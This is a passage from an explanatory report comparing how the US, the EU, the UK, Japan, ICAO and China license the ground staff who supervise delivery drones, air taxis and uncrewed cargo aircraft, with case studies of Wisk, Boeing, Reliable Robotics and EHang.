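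DroneUp defends the remote pilot, but if the FAA insists on the new position, the company wants it renamed "Remote Operational Control Specialist", with employer-run training modelled on section 135.619(f) of the federal rules. That section covers the staff who monitor air-ambulance helicopters from the ground. They need at least 80 hours of initial training and must pass their employer's knowledge and practical tests, but they do not need a pilot licence. Eighty hours may be excessive for someone watching light drones, but it is a useful comparison with five hours, since the helicopters have a pilot on board and the drones do not.

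In Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, industry leaders from other companies praised the transfer of risk management from individual pilots to companies, partly because it relieves pilots of undue liability. I agree with them when one coordinator watches many drones, since that person could not reasonably be held responsible for a software fault affecting all of them. But a coordinator also makes some decisions alone, such as whether to cancel launches as a storm approaches, and a body other than the company should also be able to hold them accountable for those.

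By contrast, FLYING reports that pilots of crewed aircraft objected to the relaxed training and oversight of drone operators and felt that the FAA had largely ignored them. The proposed Part 108 leaves out the written test and the flight test that ALPA had requested in 2016. A flight test with a control stick would make no sense for coordinators, because they will never use one. A practical test at the coordinator's own screen would be a reasonable substitute, and an FAA inspector or an approved examiner could give it.

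The pilots are partly worried about collisions, because Part 108 would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. Requiring coordinators to hold a pilot licence would do little to prevent these collisions, because an aircraft that sends no signal and that the drone cannot detect will not appear on the coordinator's screen. Better detection equipment would help more. The FAA's notice *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* reopened the comment period in January 2026 for more views on right of way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible, but not on personal certificates. This may mean the agency was satisfied with its personnel rules, but it could still change them in response to the comments from 2025.

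### The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan

The European Union puts most flights beyond visual line of sight in its "specific" category, in which a national authority normally approves an operation after assessing its risk. Article 8 of the EU's drone regulation, Implementing Regulation 2019/947, lists the abilities a remote pilot must have in this category. They include managing the flight path and automation, solving problems, handling workload and handing over control, which describes a remote supervisor's job fairly well. The authority's approval specifies the training for each operation. For one standard type of flight, over a controlled area of ground and within two kilometres of the remote pilot, the pilot must pass a theory exam and complete practical training with a drone. The regulation does not require cockpit experience for these flights. Some companies can obtain a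 certificate that lets them approve their own operations, which brings them closer to the American proposal.

The United Kingdom kept the EU's categories when it left the Union, but has since developed its own system of remote pilot certificates. Its Civil Aviation Authority has created four levels, each for a particular kind of work, from flights within the pilot's sight to more demanding flights beyond it. Organisations approved by the authority assess candidates' knowledge and practical ability with drones. Candidates do not need cockpit experience. A British delivery company also needs the authority's approval for the operation itself, even if its remote pilots hold certificates.

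Japan introduced a national drone licence in December 2022 and made it compulsory for the riskiest flights, which go beyond visual line of sight over areas where the operator has not kept bystanders out. These flights require a first-class licence and a drone certified to a matching standard. Applicants take a written test, a practical test and a medical check, though a course at a registered school can replace the government's practical test. The basic licence covers only daytime flights within sight, so delivery supervisors must pass a further assessment to fly drones out of sight. For flights over areas without bystanders, a company can ask the government for permission without employing a licence holder. Japan does not require any hours in a crewed aircraft, even for deliveries over a city.

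## What licence will supervisors of air taxis and large cargo aircraft need?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has created a licence for people who supervise several air taxis or large cargo aircraft at once. Until the FAA creates one or grants an exemption, American rules appear to require a commercial pilot licence. ICAO has created a remote pilot licence that requires no cockpit experience, but it covers only international flights under instrument flight rules. It is also designed for pilots who have more control over the aircraft than Wisk's supervisor would.

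### Passengers, weight and other traffic

Part 108, the drone rule, would cover only aircraft that weigh up to 1,320 pounds and fly no higher than 400 feet. Reliable Robotics is automating the Cessna 208B Caravan, a single-engined cargo aeroplane with a useful load of about 3,000 pounds, according to Forecast International's *Reliable Robotics Flies Uncrewed Cessna Caravan*. That load alone is more than twice the weight the rule would allow for a whole aircraft. Wisk's air taxi would cruise at three to ten times the rule's maximum height.

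A heavy aircraft also does far more damage if it crashes. An 8,000-pound cargo aeroplane flying at 160 knots has about 500 times the kinetic energy of a 110-pound delivery drone flying at 60 knots, because kinetic energy is proportional to weight and to the square of speed (73 × 7.1). The FAA can accept unlicensed coordinators partly because a falling drone does limited harm, but that reason doesn't apply to a cargo aeroplane such as a Caravan, even with nobody on board.

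The third difference is traffic. Boeing expects air taxis to fly 30 to 60 nautical miles at 110 to 120 knots, mostly in the busy airspace around a major airport. Controllers would be responsible for keeping them apart from other aircraft, and the supervisor would have to respond when a controller asked for a change of path. Boeing hopes such calls will be infrequent, but a supervisor who misunderstood one could endanger an airliner as well as the air taxi. A regulator therefore has good reason to test supervisors' knowledge of clearances and instrument procedures, which delivery coordinators would seldom need.

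### Who is the pilot in command?

Federal rules define the pilot in command as the person who has final authority and responsibility for the flight, has been designated for that role, and holds the appropriate ratings for the aircraft. Boeing's supervisor has that authority and responsibility, whatever the company calls the job. Because the definition also requires ratings, a supervisor serving as pilot in command would need a pilot's licence.

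The FAA has already applied these rules to people on the ground. When uAvionix, an American avionics company, asked for an exemption to fly drones, it called the person in charge the "remote pilot in command". The FAA used the ordinary term, "pilot in command", in its reply. It noted that without the exemption this person would have needed a commercial pilot certificate and at least a second-class medical certificate. The FAA waived both requirements, which shows that it has the power to do so. But a waiver is much easier to justify for a small drone than for an aircraft with four passengers.

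An air-taxi company would also have to follow Part 135, which normally requires a pilot in command on an instrument flight to have at least 1,200 hours of flight time, nearly five times the 250 required for a commercial licence. Those hours must include 500 of cross-country flying, 100 at night and 75 on instruments. The same minimum applies to a pilot carrying only cargo. The studies of Predator students and simulator volunteers don't support requiring supervisors to have this many hours, since none found that pilots kept getting better at supervising as their hours increased.

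The FAA also requires a type rating, a qualification for one particular model, to command a powered-lift aircraft such as Wisk's. A candidate normally earns it by flying the aircraft for an examiner, which nobody could do in Wisk's aircraft because it has no controls. Wisk's supervisors could therefore complete all the required flying hours and still be unable to qualify on the aircraft they were going to supervise.

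Boeing says its supervisors will not function as remote pilots, but it expects each flight to be able to meet the existing definition of a pilot and rules on a pilot's responsibilities. Both can be true only if the supervisor is legally a pilot but does a different job in practice. That may be a sensible way to begin, since it makes clear who is in charge, but it means Boeing must still address licensing even if it doesn't call its supervisors pilots.

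### From one aircraft to three

The American rules also assume that each aircraft has its own pilot in command on board. For example, they require crew members to be at their stations with their seat belts fastened for takeoff and landing, and pilots to look out for other traffic. Boeing acknowledges that the existing visual and instrument flight rules do not provide for supervising several aircraft, and expects to rely at first on waivers, exemptions and special agreements with air traffic control.

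For one person to supervise three air taxis, the FAA would have to settle at least four things:

- whether one person may be pilot in command of several flights at once;
- which certificate and ratings the person needs, and how to examine them without a cockpit;
- how command passes to a colleague during a flight;
- how to count experience.

Handovers are probably the easiest of these, because the federal definition already lets a company designate the pilot in command during a flight. The rule would mainly have to ensure that someone has accepted each aircraft before the previous supervisor gives it up. Boeing wants to transfer a supervisor's other flights when one has an emergency, so two changes of command could happen within a minute, when a misunderstanding would be especially dangerous.

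Hours of experience are hard to count when one person supervises several aircraft. A supervisor who watches three aircraft for a seven-hour shift might log seven hours or 21. If the minimum were 1,200 hours, they would qualify after about 171 shifts under the first method and about 57 under the second. As with Part 108's five hours, the total would matter less than what happened during the shifts.

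Boeing says each supervisor could oversee one, two or three aircraft, depending on the company's approved procedures, studies of human performance and the regulator's consent. It accepts that supervising several aircraft must prove at least as safe as flying with a pilot on board. If the FAA began with one aircraft per supervisor, it could leave most of the pilot-in-command rules unchanged and write an exemption for the parts that need a cockpit. It could then examine how supervisors performed before deciding what to require of those overseeing three aircraft.

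### ICAO's remote pilot licence

ICAO's *Annex 1 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, Personnel Licensing* (2022) goes further than any national authority discussed here in describing the requirements of a licence for large uncrewed aircraft that fly among other traffic. ICAO's member states issue licences under their own laws, and a state that cannot meet an ICAO standard must notify ICAO of the difference.

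| | ICAO remote pilot licence | US commercial pilot licence, aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 18 | 18 |
| Medical | Class 3 or Class 1 | Second class, to fly for pay |
| Flight hours | No fixed number | Normally 250 |
| Practical standard | Competencies approved by the licensing authority | Flight test with an examiner |
| Instrument flying | Included | Separate rating |
| Crewed flying | Not required | Required |

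ICAO does not list a pilot licence as a prerequisite. Applicants must complete an approved course in which an authorised instructor trains them on the remotely piloted aircraft and its control station. They must gain enough experience during the course to demonstrate the required competencies, but ICAO leaves the number of hours to the training programme. The rules on credit for earlier experience cover time operating remotely piloted aircraft but do not mention time in a cockpit.

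ICAO uses the Class 3 medical standard for air traffic controllers and Class 1 for commercial pilots. It adds that a particular person may need Class 1 because of their responsibilities or working environment. The Class 3 standard partly addresses Wisk's complaint that pilots' medical rules would exclude people who could do a desk job. International commercial flights also have an upper age limit for remote pilots, which is 60 for those working alone and 65 where the operation has more than one pilot.

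#### Knowledge and skill

The theory syllabus covers air law, weather, navigation, radio procedures, flight planning and human performance. It also covers subjects private pilots don't study, such as the types of command link and their limits, what to do when the link fails, faults in the control station, and handing an aircraft to another station. A lack of such knowledge contributed to the crash near Nogales.

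Under ICAO's rules, the licensing authority approves a set of competencies, adapted from a general framework, and decides how applicants must demonstrate them, so there is no single flight test. The authority may accept a simulator that it judges suitable for the task. It can therefore design a test around rare failures, which an examiner could not safely produce with a real aircraft. The weakness is that two states might set very different standards for licences with the same name.

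The holder also needs a rating for the class or type of aircraft and its control station. A state may restrict a rating to the cruise phase of flight. This would be useful for a company that used one team for takeoffs and landings and another for cruise, although each division of the flight adds a handover.

#### Would it suit Wisk's supervisor?

ICAO defines a remote pilot as someone with essential duties who manipulates the flight controls "as appropriate". A supervisor who can change only the route or altitude might fit that definition. The training requirements fit less well. Training must cover the aircraft's entire operating range and, for some categories of aircraft, recovery from extreme attitudes. Remote pilots who want to work at night must first receive instruction that includes takeoffs and landings. A Wisk supervisor could learn what the software does in these situations but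 could not practise flying the aircraft through them.

The licence also entitles its holder to command "an" aircraft and its associated station, but makes no separate provision for supervising several aircraft at once. Its syllabus covers freight and dangerous goods but not passenger safety. The licence therefore suits a large cargo aircraft with one remote pilot better than three air taxis with one supervisor. A state could use it as a base and add modules on passenger safety, dividing attention between flights, and knowing when to override the automation.

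Even then, ICAO's licence standards would not apply to a typical Wisk trip, because they cover only international flights under instrument rules. The FAA could apply the same standards to a half-hour flight across San Francisco Bay, but Annex 1 does not require it to.

#### When the rules apply

ICAO adopted the framework for remote pilot licences in March 2018, and the amendment became applicable that November. States had longer to prepare for the licence itself, because the provision on issuing it applies only from 3 November 2022, according to a copy of the amendment in Nemzeti Jogszabálytár, Hungary's official legal database.

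A company needs an operator's certificate, as well as a licensed remote pilot and an airworthy aircraft, to fly an uncrewed cargo aircraft across a border. ICAO called all three essential in April 2024, when it announced standards for the certificate, which resembles an airline's. The standards for operators apply from 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. An amendment to Annex 1 on licences for flights in controlled airspace and at aerodromes applies from the same date.

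Unmanned Airspace reports that ICAO was still finalising standards for how remotely piloted aircraft avoid other traffic, manage command links, and fit into air traffic control and airport operations. A company could therefore have licensed remote pilots well before they could fly these aircraft among other traffic, so the dates above do not mean that large numbers of remotely piloted freighters will soon share the sky with airliners.

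### Europe's certified category

The European Union's drone regulation puts every uncrewed flight that carries people in the certified category, the one for the highest risks. The category also covers some flights over crowds and some shipments of dangerous goods. A national authority can add an operation if the risk assessment shows that lighter controls would not be enough.

An air taxi without a pilot would therefore be in the certified category from its first passenger flight. A large cargo aircraft might not be, because its category depends on what it carries, where it flies and how far the operator can reduce the risk. DroneXL (2026) described a June proposal for EASA to let some heavy-lift drones fly under standard declarations, without a full risk assessment each time or the stricter certified rules. The proposed weight ceiling comes from an airworthiness code for light uncrewed rotorcraft,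 so the change would probably not help Caravan operators.

In the certified category, the regulation requires certification of the aircraft and the operator and, "where applicable", a licence for the remote pilot. The EU therefore expects to license individuals in at least some cases, but the regulation does not specify whether applicants will need to have flown a crewed aircraft. EASA's *Introduction of a regulatory framework for the operation of drones* (2024) proposed rules on airworthiness. EASA does not appear to have settled the requirements for the licence, so a company planning to recruit supervisors in Europe cannot yet know whom it may hire.

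Like ICAO, the EU defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. European guidance does not count flight after a lost link or during an emergency procedure as autonomous, even though nobody can change the aircraft's course then. It also distinguishes autonomous flight from automatic flight, in which the aircraft follows programmed instructions but the remote pilot can still intervene. Wisk's flights would normally count as automatic.

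This gives Wisk a reason besides usefulness to keep some commands on the supervisor's screen. An aircraft that allowed no intervention would have no remote pilot in the usual sense, and a regulator would have to decide whom to hold responsible before it could decide whom to license. EASA does not appear to have set personnel rules for passenger flights of this kind. It might license the dispatcher who releases the flight or rely entirely on the company's certificate, but in either case a remote pilot's flying skills would be irrelevant.

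### What Wisk and Reliable Robotics propose

Wisk asked whether supervisors should be commercial pilots, controllers or both, and said it would suggest requirements to the FAA. It does not appear to have answered the question or published the requirements. AIN reported that the findings of Wisk's July exercise with NASA would help to standardise procedures and reduce the workload of controllers and pilots, but did not mention qualifications.

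However, Jonathan Lovegren, Wisk's chief of autonomy and airspace integration, told Aviation Week that supervisors would "not be doing much at all" when nothing is wrong. He said that Wisk did not expect them to step in during an emergency either, because people are bad at going suddenly from a relaxed state to intense activity, and relying on them would add risk. If a critical system fails, the aircraft should start landing on its own.

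Lovegren makes a strong argument against relying on a pilot's reflexes. But in Boeing's plan, the supervisor can override the aircraft's automatic response to an emergency as long as the link works. Suppose the aircraft begins diverting to the nearest site and the supervisor, believing smoke has closed it, sends the aircraft to one farther away. The override may save lives if the supervisor is right, but it may use up the battery if they are wrong. A company that thinks human intervention adds risk should either remove the override or train and test supervisors in when to use it.

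Lovegren also expects each supervisor to oversee three aircraft when the service begins, and later five, eight, or ten or more. At the invented rate used earlier, a supervisor with three aircraft would have to intervene about once every 2.2 years, and one with ten about once every eight months. Intervening more often would give the supervisor useful practice, but nine other flights would need attention during each intervention. A licence based on supervising three aircraft should therefore not automatically cover ten.

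Reliable Robotics uses the word "pilot" more readily. In November 2023 its Caravan flew for about 12 minutes from Hollister, California, with nobody on board. Software handled taxiing, takeoff and landing, while Danah Tommalieh supervised from the company's control centre 50 miles away. Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot* reports that observers watched from the ground and FAA safety staff were present.

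Tommalieh is a commercial pilot and an engineer, according to AOPA's *Flying without a pilot*. That was a sensible choice for a first flight, when the company might have needed someone who understood both the aeroplane and the software, but it does not show that Reliable will require either background for routine deliveries. The company's announcement, reproduced in AviationPros' *Reliable Robotics Flies Large Cargo Aircraft with No One on Board*, says "a pilot on the ground" can operate the system, but Reliable does not seem to have published entry requirements for that pilot.

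Reliable can postpone the decision because it does not plan to remove the cockpit crew immediately. AIN's *Reliable Robotics Wins Military Airworthiness Approval for Remotely Piloted Caravan* (2024) reports that the company intended to certify its system first for flights with a single pilot on board, whose workload the automation would reduce. That pilot would need an ordinary commercial licence. The company was then aiming for approval by 2025, so its timetable may be out of date.

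Starting with a pilot on board could produce the evidence that regulators lack. If Reliable recorded each time the pilot corrected the system, and what knowledge the correction required, it could build a syllabus from real flights. It should also record what the pilot saw, felt or heard that the ground station did not show. Some corrections might depend on being in the aircraft, and a pilot on the ground could not make those.

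Wisk has no such intermediate stage, because its aircraft has never had a place for a pilot. Lovegren told Aviation Week that a company could not simply switch off the controls in a piloted air taxi and call it autonomous, because the aircraft would need a different design and certification programme. The engineering point is fair, but Wisk's approach means it must persuade the FAA to accept a new aircraft and a new kind of supervisor at the same time, whereas Reliable can ask for them one after the other.

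Staff of both companies contributed to *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 “Pilot” and “Flightcrew” Requirements* (Cook, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025), which considers how to apply design rules that mention a pilot to an aircraft without one. Its approach is to look for the safety purpose behind each requirement. The paper concerns airworthiness rather than licensing, but a regulator could treat a pilot's training in the same way. Pilots practise stalls, for instance, to prevent a loss of control. If the software reliably does that, the supervisor needs to know what it will do rather than how to move a control column.

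### EHang and the Chinese operator's licence

China has been faster than the United States or Europe to approve a pilotless passenger aircraft. EHang's EH216-S carries two passengers, who cannot fly it, while staff monitor it from a command centre. China's aviation regulator certified the design in October 2023. In March 2025 the regulator gave operating certificates to an EHang subsidiary in Guangzhou and a joint venture in Hefei, allowing them to offer paid sightseeing flights.

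A national regulation in force since January 2024 requires anyone who controls a small, medium or large civil uncrewed aircraft to hold an operator's licence from the aviation regulator. The EH216-S is in the large class, which begins above 150 kilograms. Applicants must complete safety training, pass an official assessment, and have no medical history that could affect their control of the aircraft, no record of drug use, and no recent convictions for certain crimes. The regulation does not require them to hold a licence to fly crewed aircraft.

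China's general rule is therefore closer to ICAO's than to the FAA's, because it requires a personal licence but not a flying background. It is less clear what extra training EHang's command-centre staff need for this aircraft, or whether everyone who monitors a flight counts as its operator. Those details matter more than the name of the licence, particularly if one person monitors several aircraft.

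EHang's experience is also a limited guide to Wisk's plans, because short sightseeing flights around approved sites involve less negotiation with air traffic controllers than trips under instrument rules near a major airport. EHang has reported tens of thousands of trial flights, but judging whether its ground staff were well qualified would also require data on how often they intervened and how well.

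| Aircraft | Authority or company | Personal licence required | Cockpit experience required | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed aircraft on international instrument flights | ICAO | Remote pilot licence | No | Licence provision from November 2022; operator standards from 26 November 2026 |
| Air taxis and large cargo aircraft of US charter or commuter carriers | FAA | Commercial pilot licence, unless exempted | Yes; normally 1,200 hours for instrument flights | Existing rules; none written for supervising several aircraft |
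| Uncrewed passenger and other highest-risk aircraft | European Union | Remote pilot licence "where applicable" | Not settled | Category exists; licence details apparently pending |
| Four-passenger air taxi | Wisk | Undecided | Undecided | Aircraft in flight test |
| Cessna Caravan | Reliable Robotics | Pilot licence for the initial onboard pilot; remote requirement unpublished | Yes for the onboard pilot; remote requirement unpublished | Uncrewed demonstration in 2023; first certification planned with a pilot on board |
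| EH216-S | China; EHang | Operator's licence for the person controlling the aircraft | Not under the general regulation | Two operators certified in March 2025 |
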